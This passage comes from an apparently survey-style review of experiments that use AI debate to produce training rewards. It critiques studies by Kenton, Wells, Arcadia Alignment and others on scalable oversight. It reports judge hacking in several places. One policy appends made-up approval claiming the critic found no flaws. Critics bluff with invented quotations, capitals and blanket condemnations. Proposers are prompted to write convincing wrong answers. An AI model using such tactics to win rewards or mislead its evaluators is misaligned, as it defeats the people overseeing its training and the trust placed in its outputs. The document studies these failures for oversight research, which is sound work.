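Another commenter pointed out that the critic and the judge always came from the same model family and might overlook the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought this likely and promised to test pairs from different families, but the rewritten post contains no such results.

### Testing a critic before using its labels

Since debate helped some judges and not others, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to produce rewards. The developer takes a small sample of the real tasks with known correct labels. The critic and the judge label the sample separately, and the developer compares their F1 scores. If the critic isn't clearly better, debate is unlikely to help. If the critic is clearly better, the developer runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only paraphrases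 them.

The audit takes little effort, and its first half follows directly from the strongest evidence in the study. However, a small sample can only detect a large advantage. With 119 puzzles, the Opus result had an interval about 20 points wide. It would also help to compare the judge's final labels with the critic's, to see whether the judge adds anything.

The audit is difficult to use in training because it needs known answers, which open-ended tasks lack. Its results also apply only to the models as they were when tested, so a developer would have to repeat the audit as the policy and the critic change during training.

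## Training a model on debate rewards: the Google DeepMind experiment

Elasky and colleagues showed that a critic can improve a weak judge's labels on a fixed set of answers, but they did not train a model on those labels. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a Google DeepMind model on rewards from a single judge and, separately, on rewards from debate. They checked the model's answers against known solutions during training.

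### Models, problems and prompts

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model that stayed frozen. The training data came from a proprietary collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Half the problems were for training and half for validation, and the accuracy figures below come from the validation half.

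To confirm that the judge was weaker than the policy, the researchers had it solve the validation problems itself, and it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model only once training was under way. The gap was never very large, since even the policy trained on the answer key peaked at 77.3%. A judge much less capable than the policy could behave differently.

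The experiment compared single-judge labelling with the solution-critique form of debate. In both, the judge voted eight times on each solution. Another run, trained on the answer key, provided a rough upper limit for comparison.

One model learned both to propose solutions and to criticise them, one turn at a time. Roughly half of every batch trained it in each role. When it trained as the proposer, each solution received only one critique, so the solution's reward depended partly on whether that critique was better or worse than usual.

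In the prompts, the proposer is "Alice" and the critic is "Bob". The solution prompt warns Alice that Bob will look for errors and that a judge, who may be less capable, must be able to follow the reasoning. The policy's solutions in the single-judge runs also mention Bob, so those runs seem to have used the same prompt even though they had no critic. In debate, the judge's prompt has an extra warning that Bob looks for flaws even in correct solutions.

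### Reward, accuracy and the judge's performance

With a single judge, the reward from its verdicts rose throughout training, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics soon peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily.

With debate, the reward rose less and MCC stayed high for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly, levelled off after about 40% of the training steps, and stayed near its peak.

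An improving policy can by itself lower a judge's MCC, but that cannot explain the single judge's continuing decline, because the policy's accuracy was also falling. The judge's MCC declined under debate too, though slowly. The paper mentions this decline in a later comparison, but its abstract describes the judge's performance as maintained throughout training.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than how high it peaks. On a task without an answer key, developers can see only the reward, so they can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training then. A single-judge run that continues too long ends with a higher reward but a worse model.

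### The gap at the peak

The table gives each method's best accuracy on the validation problems.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

To put the improvement in proportion, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the single judge and the answer key debate had closed:

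$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This is the source of the claim that debate recovers 45% of the performance gap, a difference of only about two points. Since the policy started below 66.7%, a single-judge run stopped at its peak gives more than half of the improvement from training on the answer key.

The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. For each method, they pooled all the solutions from the best stretch of each run and treated every solution as an independent trial. They acknowledge that this makes the result look too certain. Solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, because some problems are much harder than others.

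The size of the error depends on how many solutions each problem contributed. The published intervals imply about 9,600 solutions for the single judge and 6,600 for debate. If there were eight solutions per problem and their correctness had a correlation of 0.5, each sample would carry as much information as an independent sample $1 + 7 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ times smaller, and the probability would fall to about 92%. The drop would be smaller if both methods were tested on the same problems, because the effects of problem difficulty would partly cancel out.

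Pooling also hides differences between training runs. The three single-judge runs differed only in their random seed. Three of the four debate runs used different word limits for critiques (50, 100 and 150 words), and the fourth used a different critic prompt. The researchers say the debate runs varied about as much as the single-judge runs, which makes pooling reasonable. But a developer wants to know whether the next debate run would beat the next single-judge run, and the sample for answering that is four debate runs and three single-judge runs.

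The method of choosing peaks may also favour debate slightly. The researchers used the same validation results to find each run's best stretch and to measure its accuracy there, so every peak is probably a little too high. The longer a run stays near its best, the more chances there are for a lucky result to raise its peak.

The 45% is less certain than the two-point difference because it also depends on the answer-key figure, which comes from one run. Even if we accept all the published intervals, the share recovered could be between about 17% and 74%. This uncertainty hardly affects the evidence that accuracy fell after the single-judge peak. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that every policy they trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to hack the judge.

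### The slower learning rate

A more serious problem is that the two methods trained at different speeds. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value because training two players at once was otherwise unstable. Only half of each debate batch trained the model to solve problems. If progress is proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch used, a whole debate run would take the proposer about as far as the first eighth of a single-judge run with the same number of steps.

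Debate might therefore appear to resist hacking partly because the policy had less opportunity to learn it. A single-judge run at the lower learning rate, continued long enough to compensate, would test this, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one. Other laboratories can't repeat the experiment exactly because the training algorithm and the problems are proprietary.

Some evidence suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level for the remaining 60%. If debate only slowed the same process down, accuracy should still have risen, peaked and fallen, but over a longer period.

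The researchers also tested whether the two players were still learning. In one debate run, they matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the training steps, while critics improved clearly only until about 25%. After about 40%, neither side made consistent progress, so the plateau in accuracy does not look temporary. The players also did not cycle through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues had feared they might.

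But a lower learning rate can raise and lengthen a peak on its own, because smaller updates are less likely to carry the policy past a good solution. The experiment shows that debate with a lower learning rate did better than a single judge with a higher one, but not how much of the improvement came from each change.

### What the players learned to do

With a single judge, the policy learned to add commentary that imitated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge never changed, the policy's solutions must have caused the change in its evaluations.

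In one published example problem, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. In the policy's solution, any combination of letters 1 to 7 could remain and letter 9 would always come next, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders.

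In fact, the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fall in any of $k+1$ places or be missing altogether, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its solution, the policy added a long passage of made-up approval. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge would easily follow the logic, then repeated that its answer was correct. The judge restated the argument and accepted it.

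The policy took both the judge and the opponent from its prompt. If the prompt had mentioned neither, the policy might have learned other forms of hacking, perhaps ones that took longer to find. The single-judge run may therefore have collapsed as quickly as it did partly because the researchers wrote the prompt with debate in mind.

In debate, the proposer did not develop the same habits, although it still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which won a few votes but seldom a majority. Some critics had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to present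 the strongest case against the solution. Both ended up behaving the same way because the reward favoured attacking every solution.

A good critique can let the judge assess an answer without solving the problem. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a product $E \times F$, where $E$ and $F$ are sums of ratios of three positive numbers and $E + F = 8$. The proposer showed that $E$ could not be less than about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value, getting about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers give $E$ this value. The judge had tried and failed to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97, but it checked the critic's claim, agreed with it and rejected the answer.

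In this case, the flawed step showed that the final answer was wrong, but an answer can be correct despite a flawed step. Accuracy measures only the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether debate also made the policy's reasoning sounder.

The judge did not accept every objection. In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the solution. The researchers partly automated their study of such transcripts, and they say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why.

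### Word limits and the balance of the game

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers attribute the critic's advantage to speaking last, which lets it tailor its attack to the solution. Once the critic wins nearly every debate, right and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward. The proposer then has little to learn from, and any small differences in reward may be unrelated to correctness.

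To restore the balance, the researchers set a word limit in the critic's prompt and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit covered only what the judge read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but accuracy remained stable.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may also keep critics from explaining some subtle errors. The main result applies to debate with a restricted critic. A developer without an answer key would have to choose the restriction without seeing how it affects accuracy, although a critic that wins nearly every debate would be an obvious warning sign.

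The researchers worry less about dishonest critiques than about an unbalanced game, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. In their post, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. Their position is reasonable as long as right solutions still receive higher rewards than wrong ones after the critique.

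### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In separate runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely more on what the players wrote.

The single judge's performance declined fastest. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest with the single judge and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal. Training with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critic. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

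This is the only arm of the experiment in which a rebuttal improved training, and it fits the theoretical argument that a model needs a chance to defend a right answer against a misleading critique. But the speed of training could again explain the improvement. With three turns to choose from, only about a third of the updates trained the model to write solutions, compared with half when there was no rebuttal, so the model also had less practice at writing deceptive solutions.

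With the weakened judge, the critic bluffed by making up quotations, claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and putting its accusations in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections mostly concerned copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttal also used capitals and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal than when it read only a critique, which easily swayed it. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

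The single judge broke down faster, which also fits their view that hacking gets worse as the judge falls further behind the policy. It fits Wang's alternative just as well, because removing the judge's reasoning both widened that gap and made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Players prompted to mislead

The researchers also prompted the proposer to produce a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, to test whether the rewards would overcome an instruction to deceive the judge.

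At first the proposer followed its instruction to be wrong, often clumsily. In one case it had to find the smallest number $n$ for which $n$ and the whole-number parts of its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different. It tried five cases, showed that each failed, then gave 1024 as the answer without further argument. The judge nearly accepted this. It wrote that it remembered 1024 as the published answer, and it found the error only when it recalculated the roots and saw that the seventh and eighth both round down to 2. (The right answer is 4096.) In other solutions the proposer mentioned the instruction, which revealed that it was trying to be wrong.

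Training reversed this behaviour. With the normal judge, accuracy started much lower than usual but reached a similar peak, both with a single judge and with debate. Accuracy again held up better with debate. By late in training, the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems correctly, apparently because this was an easier way to win votes than hiding an error.

The deceptive prompt delayed hacking when the judge was weakened and there was no critic. The researchers suggest that the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its reward was already high, so it had less to gain from hacking.

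In a final variation with the weakened judge, both players had deceptive prompts, and the critic had to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict whether or not the solution was correct. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors that the judge accepted. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debate without deceptive prompts. The proposer can evidently learn from misleading critiques, provided that right answers still receive higher rewards on average.

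The researchers call this a mild stress test because an instruction in a prompt is easy to override. A model that had acquired a deceptive aim through earlier training might not abandon it so readily.

### Less training data

Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size for the single judge and the answer key, which led to an unexpected finding about hacking. With less data, both policies gained reward on the training problems faster but were less accurate on new ones.

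The two policies differed in how well their rewards carried over to new problems. The policy trained on the answer key earned much more on the training problems than on the validation problems, and this gap grew a great deal when data was scarce. The policy trained by the debate judge earned almost as much on the validation problems as on the training problems, and its gap grew only slightly. Debate also had the smaller gap with the full training set.

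A likely reason is that the judge makes the same errors on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A phrase that persuades the judge about a geometry problem will probably persuade it about a counting problem too. Hacking may therefore spread from a few exploitable tasks to many others, and a developer can't detect it by checking whether the reward stays high on new problems.

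### Other remedies for a single judge

Two attempts to fix single-judge labelling failed. In the first, the pairwise variant, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it judged better. Hacking developed faster, because the judge often chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution alongside a wrong one would make the error easier to spot. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation set.

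In the second, the policy had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy rose more slowly, reached a lower peak and then fell faster than with the ordinary single judge. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Neither attempt was a strong alternative to debate. The researchers did not test a judge that solves the problem before it sees the policy's answer. This method removed almost all false positives in Zhou's experiments, but a judge that solves only two thirds of these problems would wrongly reject many correct answers. The researchers argue that debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than updating a reward model during training or limiting how far the policy can change, but they did not compare debate with either method.

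In preliminary runs, debate did no better than a single judge, and sometimes worse, when the rules allowed draws or when the critic was a frozen model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. If this holds up, Elasky and colleagues' results apply less to training, because their critics were frozen models. A frozen critic that improves labels at first may become another fixed target for the policy to exploit.

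### Critics trained on the answer key

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main experiment, possibly because the critic had reached the limit of its ability to find errors. To test this, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers.

In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly stating whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, it earned a reward only when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved slowly under this reward.

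The obstacle therefore seems to be persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too random to learn from, or that the judge may change its first opinion too rarely, but they did not investigate which. In either case, a better critic alone may not bring debate much closer to the answer key's 77.3%, because the judge also has to accept the critic's arguments when they are correct.

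The first version also raises the question of whether a trained critic could replace the judge. That critic, however, learned to classify solutions from known answers, which are missing on the tasks where developers want AI judges.

### What debate training costs

Debate training takes more compute than training with a single judge because every solution needs a critique, with its own hidden reasoning, before the judge can vote on it. Debate training also takes more steps to reach peak performance.

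Sharing one model between the roles saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Two separate models would avoid this but use twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues add that debate complicates the software and generally makes reinforcement learning harder to run.

The researchers did not compare the methods using equal compute, so a single judge with more votes or longer reasoning might narrow the two-point gap at the peak. Debate needs extra compute only during training. The deployed policy answers once, without a critic or a judge, so it takes no more compute to run than one trained with a single judge.

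## Other tests of debate under optimisation

The Google DeepMind experiment used a proprietary model, algorithm and set of problems. Other groups have tested debate on open models, or have replaced training with a kind of optimisation that needs less compute. Their results raise doubts about whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, and about whether debate reduces judge hacking or only moves it from the proposer to the critic.

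### An open model with shortened reasoning

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both proposer and critic. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems, most of which the model could already solve. Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this was because the model would otherwise have had little left to learn.

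The experiment compared four sources of reward: a judge alone, a judge that also read one critique, a judge that read a four-turn debate, and the answer key. In the debate, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic had the last turn. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the policy.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every arm. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key. When Qwen itself was the judge, the arms were hard to distinguish because it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw with a single judge did not occur here, so this experiment could not show whether debate prevents it.

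In the four-turn debates, though, the Llama judge got much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof without naming an error. Sometimes the critic agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

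The policy can keep getting more accurate under such a judge because it learns from differences in reward. Suppose that the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones before the critic is trained, and 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones afterwards. If 80% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 78% to 35%. Right solutions still receive more reward on average, but the difference shrinks from 0.50 to 0.15. Wells and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread of rewards, so in this example the policy would learn at less than a third of the original speed.

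The rise in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the single-judge prompts. The experiment also had no arm with a frozen critic, so it does not show whether training the critic helped or hurt.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Prover-estimator debate has theoretical guarantees against arguments with hidden errors, but these assume near-optimal play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of a small Llama model as prover and estimator on QuALITY's questions about long stories. The prover repeatedly split its claim about an answer into smaller parts, and the estimator gave each part a probability $p$ of being true. A stronger model, such as GPT-5 mini, checked the last part several times and ruled by majority.

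The estimator's penalty for each part was the Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the part is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed its behaviour. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to complete 120 iterations.

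Guan and Hou trace the failure to four assumptions in the theory:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are calibrated | They did not improve consistently, and in a published example they stayed near 50% |
| Each claim splits into stable, relevant parts | The parts drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player finds a good response to the other | The prover hardly changed |
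| The final ruling is reliable | The rulings were noisy, and rewards were only weakly related to correctness |

The failures compounded one another. When a claim was split badly, the ruling model had to decide something vague, and its verdict then misled the estimator. Because the estimator was erratic, the prover had no consistent mistake to exploit.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale. In a run of 100 iterations, the prover received only about 20 updates, the debates were shallow, and the researchers list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The abstract describes players that learned to exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that stayed so close to its starting point. The experiment does show that the right incentives are not enough to start learning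 when the models are too weak to play the game. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, then training the prover against a frozen estimator, and finally training both together.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment proposed a way to study debate without changing any model's parameters. It uses *best-of-$n$ selection*, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. Khan and colleagues had used a similar method to choose persuasive arguments, but they measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia's researchers apply best-of-$n$ selection to the proposer and critic together and measure how often the selected solution is right, which is closer to what a developer wants from training.

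For each question, the proposer writes a pool of $N$ solutions, and the critic writes several critiques of each one. The judge scores every combination. If the draws are made with replacement, the probability that best-of-$n$ selects the solution with rank $r$, counting up from the lowest score, is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $r$, and the subtracted term is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The critic's selection works the same way but favours critiques after which the judge gives the solution a low score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and researchers can vary $n$ separately for each player.

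Suppose the pool contains one right solution, A, and two wrong ones, B and C, with two critiques of each. The numbers are invented and show the judge's probability that the solution is right.

| | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average of both critiques | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
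| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times out of four, because it uses the other only when both draws produce it. A's value is therefore $0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.625$.

Best-of-3 selection picks the top-ranked solution 70% of the time, the middle one 26% and the lowest 4%. With the judge alone, B ranks first, so selection raises the average score from 0.65 to 0.79 while accuracy falls from 33% to 26%, a small example of judge hacking. With an ordinary critic, A ranks first, so accuracy is 70%. The best-of-2 critic lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 70%.

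Optimising the critic matters only when it changes the order of A and B. If the two critiques had left B with scores of 0.50 and 0.90, B's average of 0.70 would have put it ahead of A. A best-of-2 critic would have lowered that average to 0.60 and put A ahead again. A misleading critique of A could just as easily have the opposite effect.

### More rounds helped, but a stronger critic did not

Arcadia Alignment's main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The judge answered with a single word, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. The researchers also tried two other debaters and two other judges. They chose 28 questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, taken from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an older set of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F (theorems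 to prove in Lean, a language whose software checks the proof). Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, which cost about $500 in calls to the debater.

Optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer won more debates with wrong proofs.

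Some of debate's benefit could come from the extra text alone, so the researchers gave the proposer a larger reasoning budget, equal to the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the longer reasoning did better on the Lean proofs. Letting the judge reason before its verdict on programming problems improved the results of the arm with no critic but did not change the other conclusions.

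Optimising the critic made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, but the researchers say the experiment does not settle whether such optimisation is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. On programming problems with a rebuttal, accuracy rose slightly, but the researchers could not distinguish this gain from chance. The questions may also have left too little room for improvement once a critic was present.

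One published example shows what selecting a stronger critique can mean. The task is to find the average number of steps a random walk from the centre takes to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$. The program used a guessed formula, $NM(NM+N-1)$, which happens to fit the sample case. One critique tried $N=2$, $M=1$, calculated an answer of 6, and noted that the formula agreed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A second critique tried the same case, calculated an answer of 4, and said the formula was wrong. The judge's score dropped to zero.

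Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the two ends, and from there the walk takes four more steps on average to reach the other. The verdict was right because the program was wrong on this input, but both critics had miscalculated. Selection favoured the critique whose mistake happened to count against the program, and the judge did not detect it. The same kind of error would cause a correct program to be rejected.

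A follow-up analysis separated two uses of additional critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which removes some of the noise, had a large effect. Having the critic search for the most damaging critique had very little effect, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's contribution in this experiment therefore came from many independent opinions about each solution, rather than from a contest between two players who adapt to each other.

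### Perfect players and a judge that adapts

Researchers can apply much stronger optimisation in a game small enough to calculate every player's best move. A new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game, from August 2026, takes this approach. Each image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, sees only four. In consultancy, one player claims what the image shows and reveals all four cells. In debate, that player reveals two cells and an opponent reveals the other two, choosing those that most reduce the judge's confidence in the claim. The main measure is how often the first player's claim is correct.

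When the judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen, debate beat consultancy on all six image sets, by 5 to 23 points. On one altered set of handwritten digits, the first player was right 93% of the time in debate and 72% in consultancy. A perfect consultant could find the rare combinations of cells that misled the judge, and an opponent made them harder to reach.

However, averaging the frozen judge's output over every possible choice of four cells gave 95% on the same digits, with no player choosing the evidence. Even at the level of optimisation most favourable to it, debate never beat this average by more than 3 points on any set. Like Arcadia's follow-up, this result suggests that much of debate's benefit against a frozen judge comes from smoothing out the judge's errors.

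The researchers then retrained the judge during the game, using the cells that the players chose. Both methods could consider 1,296 possible plays per image. When the judge could also see the player's claim, debate's advantage disappeared. On ordinary digits, consultancy and the better forms of debate all scored about 94%, while debates in which the players took turns choosing single cells scored about 88%.

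The frozen judge is closer to RLAIF, where judges usually stay frozen during training. Retraining the judge also required true labels, which open-ended tasks lack. The game omits most of what debate is meant to provide, because the players only choose evidence and cannot explain anything. Its judge was limited by missing information about the image, whereas a judge of a long proof has the information but cannot work through it.

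### Teaching a weak model to use debates

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one, and researchers check whether it becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used debate to improve the teacher. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. Four copies of Qwen-7B, each given different debates, then trained on the questions, debates and true labels for half of the data. Their averaged predictions became the labels for the other half, and Qwen-14B trained on those labels.

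The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model classified correctly. The first three datasets contain questions about science or short texts, and the fourth contains human preferences between assistants' answers.

| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels with debate | Strong model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
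| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Lang and colleagues emphasise the share of the gap between the weak model and true labels that each method recovered. On SciQ, debate raised this share from 44% to 76%, but the gap is only 3.4 points, so accuracy rose by 1.1 points. On the preference data, the share doubled from 35% to 70%, but this means little because every model scored near chance on a choice between two options. The method also averages four weak models, so its lead over ordinary weak labels cannot be attributed to debate alone.

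*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already described a weak model that labelled SciQ answers after reading a debate. Both methods produce the labels before the strong model trains, so the strong model cannot adapt its answers to the judge, and neither method tests judge hacking. They are evidence that a weak model can extract something useful from debates, though in Lang and colleagues' case only after the weak model was trained on true labels.

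### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer, because frozen critics did no better than a single judge in their preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a prompted critic was about as useful as an optimised one. Both results can be right, but the reasons for them suggest different remedies.

Best-of-$n$ selection is a limited form of optimisation because it can make any one solution at most $n$ times as likely as before. If one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that deceives the judge, best-of-10 selection raises that to at most one in 1,000. Reinforcement learning repeats the process thousands of times and carries what it learns from one question to the next. In the Google DeepMind run with a single judge, commentary imitating the judge or critic spread to nearly every solution. A frozen critic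 may work well on solutions selected from a proposer's ordinary output but still fail against a proposer that has learned, over a full training run, which flaws the critic misses.

The experiments also used different numbers of critiques. Arcadia's arm without critic optimisation averaged each solution's value over the whole pool of critiques, while the Google DeepMind experiment used one critique per solution when the proposer was learning. A single critique from a frozen model is a noisy signal. Averaging several such critiques might provide some of the benefit that Kenton and colleagues attribute to training the critic, but nobody has reported a comparison of the two.

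The Google DeepMind result is the more direct evidence because it comes from training, but the runs were preliminary. A better test would train the same policy against a frozen critic with one critique, a frozen critic with several, and a learning critic with several. If averaging over several critiques from a frozen critic were enough to keep the judge accurate late in training, developers could avoid the instability of training two players at once. If only the learning critic kept the judge accurate, that would support the original case for debate, in which each player has to keep adapting to the other.

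### Whether hacking falls or moves to the critic

The disagreement over judge hacking involves two experiments that both used reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough that the policy starts below 67% | Mostly solved before the limit on reasoning |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
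| Policy's accuracy with a single judge | Rises, then falls | Rises |
| Policy's accuracy with debate | Rises and stays near its peak | Rises further than with a single judge |
| Judge during debate training | Stays accurate for much longer than alone | Rejects more right answers |

The difference in critique length is probably the most important. Wells and colleagues allowed responses of 768 tokens, which can hold several times as many words as Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their early runs, the critic won almost every debate. They now think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless something restricts them. If so, the results from Wells and colleagues show what happens when the restriction is too weak.

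The judge also matters. When Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's reasoning, the critic bluffed and used capital letters, much as Wells and colleagues' critic relied on emotive language. A rebuttal partly restored that judge's performance, but the proposer spoke last in that setup. The critic spoke last in Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, which showed the worst hacking. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, and having both sides give their closing statements simultaneously.

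The choice of problems explains less about the critic, but it affects what the gains in accuracy mean. A policy that can already solve most problems may improve by learning to fit its solutions into 768 tokens, which requires less of the judge than teaching the policy new mathematics. The problems in the Google DeepMind experiment were harder, so the policy had more to learn and could mislead the judge with more wrong solutions.

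An opponent seems to discourage some tricks by the model whose answers are rewarded. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, models trained as debaters quoted more evidence from the text, while models trained as consultants repeated themselves more and learned arguments that persuaded their own judge but not other judges. In the mathematics experiments, the remaining hacking came mostly from the critic and produced false rejections. These harm a policy less than false acceptances do, as long as right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones.

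How much this matters depends on whether developers keep using the critic after training. Wells and colleagues expect that developers would typically use the trained model's solutions without a debate, in which case a dishonest critic slows learning somewhat. Under Buhl and colleagues' safety case, developers would run debates while the model is deployed and rely on the verdicts. A critic that has learned to condemn everything would make those verdicts useless, even if it had helped to train a more accurate proposer.

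## Labels for open-ended work, where there is no answer key

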